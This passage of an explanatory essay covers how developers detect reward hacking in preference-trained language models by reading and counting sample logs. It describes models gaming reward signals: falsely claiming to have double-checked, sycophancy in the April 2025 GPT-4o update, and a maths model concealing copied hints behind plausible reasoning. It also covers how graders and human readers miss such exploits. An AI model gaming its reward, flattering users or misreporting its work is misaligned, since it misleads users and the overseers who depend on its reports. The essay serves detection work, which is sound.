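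One correction for length bias adds α(length of chosen − length of rejected) to the margin inside the DPO loss. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the pair starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0. Its gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. Among policies with the same average length, the corrected ones had win rates almost 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened answers by 10–40% compared with ordinary DPO.

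Correcting for length doesn't remove over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length-corrected policy also got worse with too much training, and the correction may even have sped up the decline. The policy must have had other shortcuts, which monitoring length alone would not reveal.

### From an odd sample to a tested shortcut

Developers can start looking for such shortcuts systematically by sorting a sample log by reward, because an exploit that matters raises the score. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs that schedule data transfers in the cloud, and another program scored them. Reading the results by hand, the researchers found programs that searched the running code for functions with names such as "eval" and "sim", used them to score candidate solutions,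 and submitted the best. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above that threshold. This was a search over programs, not preference training, but it shows that the highest-scoring outputs can be exploits. The threshold is crude because it would also discard a real breakthrough.

Sorting samples by their gain in reward over the starting model can be even more informative. For models that handle images and text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploits were more common in samples that outscored the starting model's than in samples overall. In one run on chart questions, where the reward checked only the answer's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

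An invented example illustrates the rest of the procedure. A developer is training a cooking assistant with a reward model and samples one answer to each of 200 fixed prompts at every evaluation. The average reward is rising steadily.

| | Start | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Answers that end "I have double-checked this." | 4 | 70 | 170 |

At first the developer has only the top row. At step 1,000, for each prompt, she subtracts the reward for the reference model's answer from the reward for the policy's answer, then reads the 20 policy answers with the largest gains. Seventeen of them end with "I have double-checked this." The reference model's answers to these prompts are almost the same, but without that sentence.

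She follows one prompt across the run, a question about how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. At the start, the policy writes "About ten minutes" and gets a reward of 0.9. At step 1,000, it writes the same answer with the new ending and gets 1.8. At step 2,000, it writes "About four minutes. I have double-checked this," which is wrong but still gets 1.7.

The developer now forms a falsifiable hypothesis that the closing sentence raises the reward whatever comes before it. She then finds the sentence in 70 of the 200 answers at step 1,000. At that rate, about seven of 20 randomly chosen answers would contain it, compared with the 17 she found by sorting. By step 2,000, the average rate was 17 in 20, so sorting would no longer have singled out the sentence if she had started then, but comparing the answers with the reference model's would still have worked.

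A count shows only that the sentence and high rewards go together, and the policy may simply be adding the sentence to its best answers. To test whether the sentence itself raises the score, the developer deletes it from the 170 answers at step 2,000 and has the reward model score them again. Their average score falls by 0.9. Adding the sentence to the reference model's answers raises their scores by 0.9, whereas adding a harmless sentence of the same length raises them by only 0.1, so length isn't the main cause. The share of answers with the sentence has grown by 83 percentage points, so this four-word sentence accounts for about 0.83 × 0.9 ≈ 0.75 of the rise in average score, or three quarters of the apparent progress.

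This test takes little compute because it scores existing answers instead of generating new ones, and developers can run it before they train a policy. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward models scored the edited versions higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. The test also revealed that the model was biased toward length. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

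Rescoring works less well in a DPO run without a separate reward model. The developer could calculate the implicit reward with and without the closing sentence, but that would mostly show that the policy has learned to write it. Searching the preference pairs for the sentence is more useful. If it appears in 6% of chosen answers and 1% of rejected ones, the data are the likely source.

None of these tests can determine whether the sentence is unwanted. In this example it clearly is, because the policy has not double-checked anything. But a sentence such as "Wash your hands after handling raw chicken" could have produced the same counts and scores, and the developer might have wanted it.

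### Does the reader need to know what to look for?

One might object that the developer found the shortcut because the example was built around it. Real logs contain hundreds of differences between the policy and the reference model, and most are harmless. On this view, a reader will find only the exploits she already suspects, and she could count those with a script instead of reading samples.

The historical cases support this only in part. Readers did not need a theory of reward models to see that the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study had gone wrong, or that GPT-2 was answering innocent passages with sexual text. The researchers who studied cloud scheduling appear to have found their exploit by reading programs, and they wrote the filter afterwards. Comparing the policy's answer with the reference model's also makes the task easier, because the reader only has to notice a change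 and can work out later whether the reward caused it.

Reading samples may not be enough to identify reward exploitation. Several groups noticed that answers grew longer during reinforcement learning but, according to Singhal and colleagues, largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. They did not test whether length explained the reward. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, can also pass for politeness in any single answer.

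Automated methods can reduce the need for a reader to suspect a particular exploit in advance. *IR³* (2026) takes many answers from a trained model and a baseline to the same prompts and infers a reward function that would explain the differences. It then breaks this function into features and estimates how much each contributes to exploitation. The features identified exploiting answers with over 90% precision. The method works without a guess about the shortcut as long as answers from both models are available, as they are in a good sample log. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains one model to find exploits in a reward model while a second learns to detect them. This can reveal weaknesses before a developer's own policy exploits them, though the policy may later find different ones.

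The objection is strongest when the answer shows no sign of the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on maths problems whose prompts contained a hint that gave away the answer. The model learned to copy the hint and write out reasoning that concealed the copying. A reader would see a sensible derivation and a correct result, even when comparing them with the work of a model that did not exploit the hint.

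The researchers exposed the copying by removing the hint from the prompt or replacing it with a wrong one, which made the model fail. They count a response as an exploit if it earns the reward only while the loophole exists. A developer can run the same test on any prompt that might contain a shortcut, but must generate new samples because the logged ones look fine.

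## What human and model readers notice and miss

Most failures leave some trace in the text, though a maths answer copied from a hidden hint leaves none. Whether anybody acts on a trace depends on who is reading, what they compare the text with and how much time they have. At OpenAI in April 2025, readers noticed such a trace, but the company released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

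OpenAI periodically updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with more supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using rewards from many sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). OpenAI's shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

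Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new model and seemed to like it. Internal experts spent time talking with the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said it "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' impressions, and it chose to release it.

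The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

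OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

The testers talked with the model rather than reading a sample log, so they could follow up a suspicion with another question and notice over many turns how eager the model was to please. A log of single answers to fixed prompts would have shown less of this, but it would have put the old and new answers to the same question side by side and let a second person check exactly what the first one read. A developer with a log can still easily end up where OpenAI did, with readers who are uneasy about a model whose metrics look good.

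### What the testers knew

One reading of the case is that people noticed a problem that the metrics did not detect. The programmer Willison (2025) said OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI agrees that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of such signals before a release.

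Alternatively, the testers' warning may have been too vague to use. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Testers presumably also feel uneasy about some updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI has not published how often this happens. Without that number, an outsider can't tell how much weight to give a tester's report that a model feels "slightly off". Lambert, who trains models himself, writes that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with a model that seems strange, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

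Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, make the second reading harder to accept. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the model had seemed too keen to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account could still be accurate if this discussion never reached the formal test reports. In that case, the testers had a name for the problem but lacked a way to measure it and the power to stop the launch. Measuring it was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

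The case also shows a weakness of comparing a model only with its predecessor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. A tester who compared the April model with the March one would have seen only the latest increase in sycophancy.

### Readers who accept more wrong answers

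OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, but readers sometimes notice nothing wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures how often that happens. In the study, people judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older of the two routes described at the start. They weren't told which version had written each answer.

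Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each of two tasks. In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

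The question-answering model was trained once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from users' votes on a public chatbot site. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Readers' wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that readers accepted, before and after |
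|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that readers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, readers of the trained model did worse than chance. They put in as much effort as readers of the original model, using the full three minutes on questions for both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

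The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. For example, it would start an argument for answer A and finish it in favour of B. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples may be misled in the same way.

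### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this work but came to doubt it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This looked suspicious, so they checked the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. A policy trained this way can learn to sound convincing, but it can't learn which answers are correct.

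After the researchers restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the original result was largely due to bugs. But in their control experiment, which used the newer model with the truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it cannot be the only reason the original model got worse.

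Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They also said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate people with no time to check a long article. The first point is fair, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer.

The critique does not overturn the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part, and they tested neither the specific reward model nor the programming task, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. The critique does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such answers. The error rates in the table are therefore best taken as a demonstration of how badly readers can do, not as an estimate of how often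 this happens.

The episode is also a small success for reading samples. The reward was rising and the charts looked like the published ones, but somebody noticed that the model kept giving the same letter, which led to the discovery of the bug.

### Why training for approval can hide errors

Training a policy on reader approval can make its errors harder to spot, even if the policy has no intention to deceive. Suppose it writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 contain a mistake that a reader would spot and 20 contain one that a reader would miss. The reader approves 80 answers and catches half of the errors. After training on approval, the policy stops writing the 20 visibly bad answers. Suppose ten of them become correct and the other ten acquire a subtler mistake that the reader misses. The policy has improved from 60 right answers to 70, but the reader now approves all 100 and catches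 none of the 30 remaining errors.

The reader is as skilled as before, but training has removed the errors that this skill could detect. This also applies to a developer with the same habits.

Small biases can also grow. Take two versions of an answer that are equally good except that one flatters the user, and let q be the probability that a labeller prefers the flattering one. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns this preference gives flattery a lead of log( q / (1 − q) ). The formula for the best policy then multiplies the odds of the flattering version by

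( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

With q = 55% and β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model flattered in 5% of such cases, the fully trained policy does so in 28%, even though the labellers' bias was slight. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so 28% is an upper estimate for these numbers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives general conditions under which a bias in preference data becomes a drift in the model's behaviour.

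*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language both rose after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before RLHF. On questions meant to test political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

People are also unreliable at explaining their own judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online annotators choose the better of two answers and then explain the choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. A reader's note in a sample log may therefore give a reason made up after the judgement.

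### Language models as readers

A language model can read every sample in a log without the boredom that affects human readers. Evaluators usually use it as a grader, giving it the prompt, the answer and a written rubric, and it returns a verdict. Its errors are easy to measure if somebody has already labelled the texts.

Most recent measurements concern agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs or using other tools. The saved record of those steps, called a transcript, is longer than the answers in a typical preference-training log, and the failures are mostly ways of cheating at programming tasks, so the rates below may not apply exactly to preference-training logs.

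Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 transcripts, 249 of them clean and the rest containing some form of reward hacking. They score graders by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that deserve it) with recall (the share of bad transcripts that the grader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

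The score is the average of two values, one calculated for the hacked transcripts and one for the clean ones. Reading one transcript at a time, the best grader, GPT-5.2, scored 45%, while random guessing would score about 50% on a set with these proportions. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean transcript when it read them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks.

The graders did much better when they read transcripts in groups. GPT-5.2 reached 63% with up to ten side by side, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 34 percentage points. Groups worked best when most of the transcripts were clean, presumably because unusual behaviour is easier to notice next to normal behaviour. This is a reason for developers to give a grader the policy's answer together with several others to the same prompt, including the reference model's.

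Even in groups, the graders were much better at recognising mechanical tricks, such as editing a test, than tricks that depend on what the user wanted. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. False alarms were less of a problem, as the graders unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the clean transcripts. However, the transcripts are artificial, and the graders were the leading models of January 2026, so newer models may do better.

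Other results range from good to useless. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a model caught 71.3% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), F1 against human grades ranged from 0.74 for a GPT-5.4 grader looking for guessing to 0.14 for a Claude Sonnet 4.6 grader looking for broken tools. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged each of 40 transcripts three times. Its majority verdicts missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs.

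The *BenchShield* result is so poor partly because the model saw the task, the transcript and the official outcome, but no record of what had happened on the computer or how the outcome was produced. The transcript shows what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected its reward. Grading chat answers involves a milder version of the same problem, since a grader without access to sources can't tell an invented statistic from a real one.

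A grader with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 2,000 samples exploit the reward, and a grader performs as in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. It catches about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 99 others, so only about one flag in eight is correct. The flags are still useful because a person can read 113 samples but not 2,000. The same paper reports a cheaper detector, which uses a small network to turn each transcript into a vector and a simple classifier to label it. This detector caught 83.0% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate and cost between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much to run. However, it had to be trained on labelled examples of the failure.

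Model graders can also change their verdicts under pressure. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then pressed them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. Most of these models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ, but leading questions are easy to avoid. A developer should not ask a grader "Isn't the second answer a bit flattering?" and treat a yes as confirmation.

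### Finding differences nobody asked about

Several tools help people explore transcripts without a fixed rubric. Docent has a language model answer questions about them, and Inspect Scout runs "scanners", each a set of instructions for finding one kind of event. *Transect* (2026) builds on Inspect Scout and places the results of several scanners on a timeline of the run, with links to the supporting passages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises starting with a broad query such as "identify any errors" and giving the scanner an "other" category so it can report something new. Keyword search is less reliable. In one evaluation where models had done unexpectedly badly, some transcripts contained clear refusals that used none of the obvious words.

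When a sample log includes the reference model's answers, a more direct method is to have a language model describe how they differ from the evaluated model's answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For each prompt, a language model listed differences between the two answers. A program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more".

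They then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, where a judge model decided whether the behaviour appeared and in whose answer:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears in the predicted model's answer / prompts where it appears

A hypothesis about a model's behaviour can be accurate even when the behaviour is rare. One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was right every time the behaviour appeared, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of prompts, so someone reading 20 answers would probably have seen one case or none. The method also showed that this model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

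The method detected undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including more frequent use of tables. Kempf and colleagues checked this with an ordinary text search and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

The method failed on a model trained to assume, without being told, that its user is a woman. So did a rival method that looks for differences in how a separate "reader" network represents the answers internally. The model's answers to these prompts never showed the assumption, and both methods reported only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues also note that their tests can show whether a reported difference is real, but not how many differences went unreported.

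### How to read a log more reliably

A developer who has spent a week on a training run wants the new answers to be better, so the simplest precaution is to hide which model wrote each answer, as Wen and colleagues did. The program should also randomise which answer appears on the left. Wu recalls an old experiment in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position. Blinding does wear off, because a reader will recognise the new model by the fifth prompt if, for example, it writes longer answers.

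Reading answers side by side helps people as well as model graders, but it works badly when both answers share a fault, as the March and April versions of GPT-4o did. Comparing them with a few answers from a much older model, or with a written description of what a good answer does, makes the shared fault easier to notice.

Readers should write down their criteria before they start reading. The criteria should be specific enough for a second person to check, such as "Does the answer praise the user's idea before assessing it?" A broad question such as "Is the answer good?" invites the kind of after-the-fact reasons that Wu's annotators gave. Wu recommends explicit criteria for this reason, though the study did not test whether they help. Readers should also keep a space for remarks, since a form with five questions about length and tone would not record a factual error such as calling Lucifer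 a planet.

Two people should read at least some of the same samples without talking to each other first. Their raw agreement can be misleading. If each flags 10 of 100 answers and they have five in common, they agree on 90% of the answers, but two people flagging at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A low value often means that the criteria are unclear, but it can also mean that one reader is unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

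A second model is a weaker safeguard than a second person. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best model graders agreed with one another (kappa 0.81) about as much as a single grader agreed with itself across three runs (0.80). Using three different models was hardly more independent than running one model three times, so if one model misses a hack, the others will probably miss it too.

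Time and evidence matter more than the factors above for judging whether an answer is correct. Three minutes with a long passage was not enough for experienced readers recruited through Upwork to make that judgment well. Checking ten answers against a source, or running ten programs on difficult inputs, is better than forming an impression of a hundred.

A reader who notices something odd should count how often it occurs. OpenAI did this when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, that personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes them about 78 times as common per answer as they were elsewhere. OpenAI then compared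 the scores of answers to the same problem with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that personality was higher for answers that mentioned them. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI's employees soon noticed goblins again.

Testers could also have turned the unease about GPT-4o into a count. They could have given the old and new models the same 200 business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own idea and once as the idea of somebody the user distrusts. The verdict should be the same both times, because the plan is the same. If the old model approved only the user's own version in 12 cases and the new model did so in 60, the testers would have had a number to weigh against the A/B test. This works because flattery is easy to provoke and recognise once a reader suspects it. A reader who finds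 a false argument convincing would never think to start such a count, so the third premise fails in that case unless the reader checks answers against something other than the text itself.

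## How many samples a check needs

Even a reader who never misses a failure can find only the failures that are in the log. The fourth premise is that a sample small enough to read is large enough to contain the failures that matter. Whether this is true depends mostly on how common those failures are.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers contain a certain failure, and a developer reads n answers to independently chosen prompts. Each answer is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

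1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of its answers, a developer who reads 64 of them has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of seeing at least one failure. The developer is therefore more likely than not to miss a failure that would affect 10,000 of every million answers.

If a fraction p of a model's answers are failures, the chance that a sample of n answers contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reader who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) answers. If the reader recognises only half of the failures, p/2 replaces p.

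| Failure rate | Chance that 64 answers include one | Answers needed for a 95% chance | Answers needed if the reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 96% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The last column assumes that the reader recognises half of the failures she sees, but readers in Wen and colleagues' study recognised fewer than half in the trained model's arguments about long passages. The column also assumes that she misses failures at random. If she always misses one kind, such as an invented statistic, reading more answers will not help her find it.

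A few samples are enough to reveal the problem when training has ruined most of the output. In Li and colleagues' main run, 96% of samples were degenerate, so a check of two samples would have included at least one degenerate sample more than 99% of the time.

The table also somewhat understates how useful reading is in general, because a reader is looking for more than one failure. If ten different failures each affect 1% of answers and never occur together, a sample of 64 answers has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. Reading a small sample is therefore better for learning that something is wrong than for ruling out any particular problem.

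Reading samples at every evaluation step also helps. If a 1% failure persists through ten evaluations, each with 64 new prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 99.8%, though the developer may not see it until late in the run.

### What a clean sample rules out

If none of the 64 answers contains the failure, its rate could still be well above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an upper bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

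(1 − p_max)ⁿ = 0.05, so p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 64, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.6%, but not that it is below 1%. (A common shortcut, 3/n, gives a bound of 4.7%.) If she recognises only half of the failures, the bound rises to about 9%.

A single failure in 64 answers doesn't determine the rate either. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.4%, so this kind of failure could affect anywhere from about one answer in 2,500 to one in 12. The failure does show that the model can produce such text, and a sample without failures wouldn't disprove that.

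Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change somebody's mind about two possible failure rates. The odds of the higher rate shrink by the factor

[ (1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low) ]ⁿ

Finding no failures in a few hundred samples is strong evidence about the rate of a common failure but almost none about the rate of a rare one. If a model fails on none of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, someone who had thought failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of only 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%.

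### Several answers to one prompt

Many logs contain several answers to each prompt, and a reader needs these to detect a loss of variety. But a total of 64 answers spread over 16 prompts is usually less informative about rare failures than one answer to each of 64 prompts.

Suppose the policy always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The second, third and fourth answers to a prompt then add nothing, and the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, instead of 47%. If every prompt instead has the same 1% chance of a bad answer, the repeated answers are as good as new prompts. For m prompts with k answers each, the general formula is

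1 − ( average of (1 − p_x)ᵏ )ᵐ

where p_x is the failure rate on prompt x and the average runs over the prompts that the developer might have picked. The average is never smaller than (1 − p)ᵏ, so for a fixed number of answers, repeating prompts can't improve the chance of detection.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they test several cows from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction called the design effect:

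D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (no more alike than animals from different herds) to 1 (identical). If each prompt is treated as a herd and each answer as an animal, four answers per prompt with ρ = 0.5 give D = 2.5, so 64 answers carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. If all 64 are clean, the upper bound is roughly 11% instead of 4.6%.

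The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the test's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

Sampling more answers per question makes an average score more precise, but each extra answer helps less. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller shows that sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average. Doubling the number of questions and sampling one answer to each would also halve it, with half as many answers in total.

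### Failures that the prompts cannot trigger

If a policy fails only when users write in Portuguese, a reader will find no failures in a log without Portuguese prompts, however many answers the log contains. So when a sample contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate applies to users only if their prompts are similar to those in the sample.

The obvious remedy is to sample from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI picked ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. A grader model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale.

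Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model makes a superficial call to a search tool as if it were a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors more to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, than to changes in what users asked.

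Developers without users can test a model on prompts from public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI's models answered about 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of responses. On average, the predictions of real-world misbehaviour rates were wrong by a factor of about three or four. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with long tasks and tool use, which are so rare in WildChat that more samples from it would not have corrected the errors.

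### Looking where failures are likely

A developer who suspects a particular failure can use prompts likely to provoke it. Suppose 1% of users' requests are unsafe and the policy wrongly complies with 20% of them, so 0.2% of all its answers are bad. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, she would need 1,497 answers to randomly chosen prompts but only 14 answers to unsafe prompts.

But she can't directly estimate the overall rate of bad answers. If three of 14 answers are bad, she has an estimate for unsafe requests like these. To get an overall rate from it, she also needs to know how common such requests are and how often the policy fails on everything else. If the prompts are much more provocative than what users write, the estimate will be too high even for the unsafe requests users make.

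Williams and colleagues compared their random sample with prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the random sample predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the provocative prompts. Overall, though, the random sample predicted rates no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

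Provocative prompts can still give strong evidence about whether a model has a problem. Kaur points out that this depends on how differently good and bad models respond to them. If 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones fail a test, passing it once cuts the odds that a model is bad by a factor of nine, but if 90% of both fail, passing leaves the odds unchanged. Running the same prompts on the reference model is a simple way to check for this.

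**Sampling by category** keeps a link to the overall rate. The developer divides prompts into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by how common the groups are:

overall rate = Σ (share of group in real use × failure rate in group)

Suppose real use is 90% everyday questions, 9% programming and 1% unsafe requests. A random sample of 60 prompts has a 55% chance of containing no unsafe requests. If the developer instead takes 20 prompts from each group and finds failures only in ten answers to unsafe requests, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%. But 20 clean answers to everyday questions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% in that group, which makes up most of real use. An equal split therefore helps the developer find failures in small groups but gives only weak evidence that the overall rate is low.

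Reading extremes, such as the answers with the largest gain in reward, can be done with samples the program has already generated. It can reveal that a failure exists, but the share of failures among the extremes is not an estimate of the overall rate. In the cooking-assistant example, using that share as the estimate would have given 85% instead of 35%.

How much a clean result proves depends on how the failure affects an answer's rank by reward. If every failing answer would rank above all the others, 20 clean answers from the top of a list of 2,000 show that the whole list is clean, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. If the failure doesn't affect reward, the bound is 14%, the same as for 20 random answers. If it lowers reward, failing answers are more likely to be near the bottom of the list, where the reader hasn't looked. The developer rarely knows which case applies,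 which is another reason to include some random answers.

One advantage of using a model grader to select the answers is that developers can measure how many failures it misses. If a grader known to catch 71% of cases of a certain failure reads 2,000 independent answers, and a careful person finds that all its flags are false alarms, the upper bound on that failure's rate is about 0.21%.

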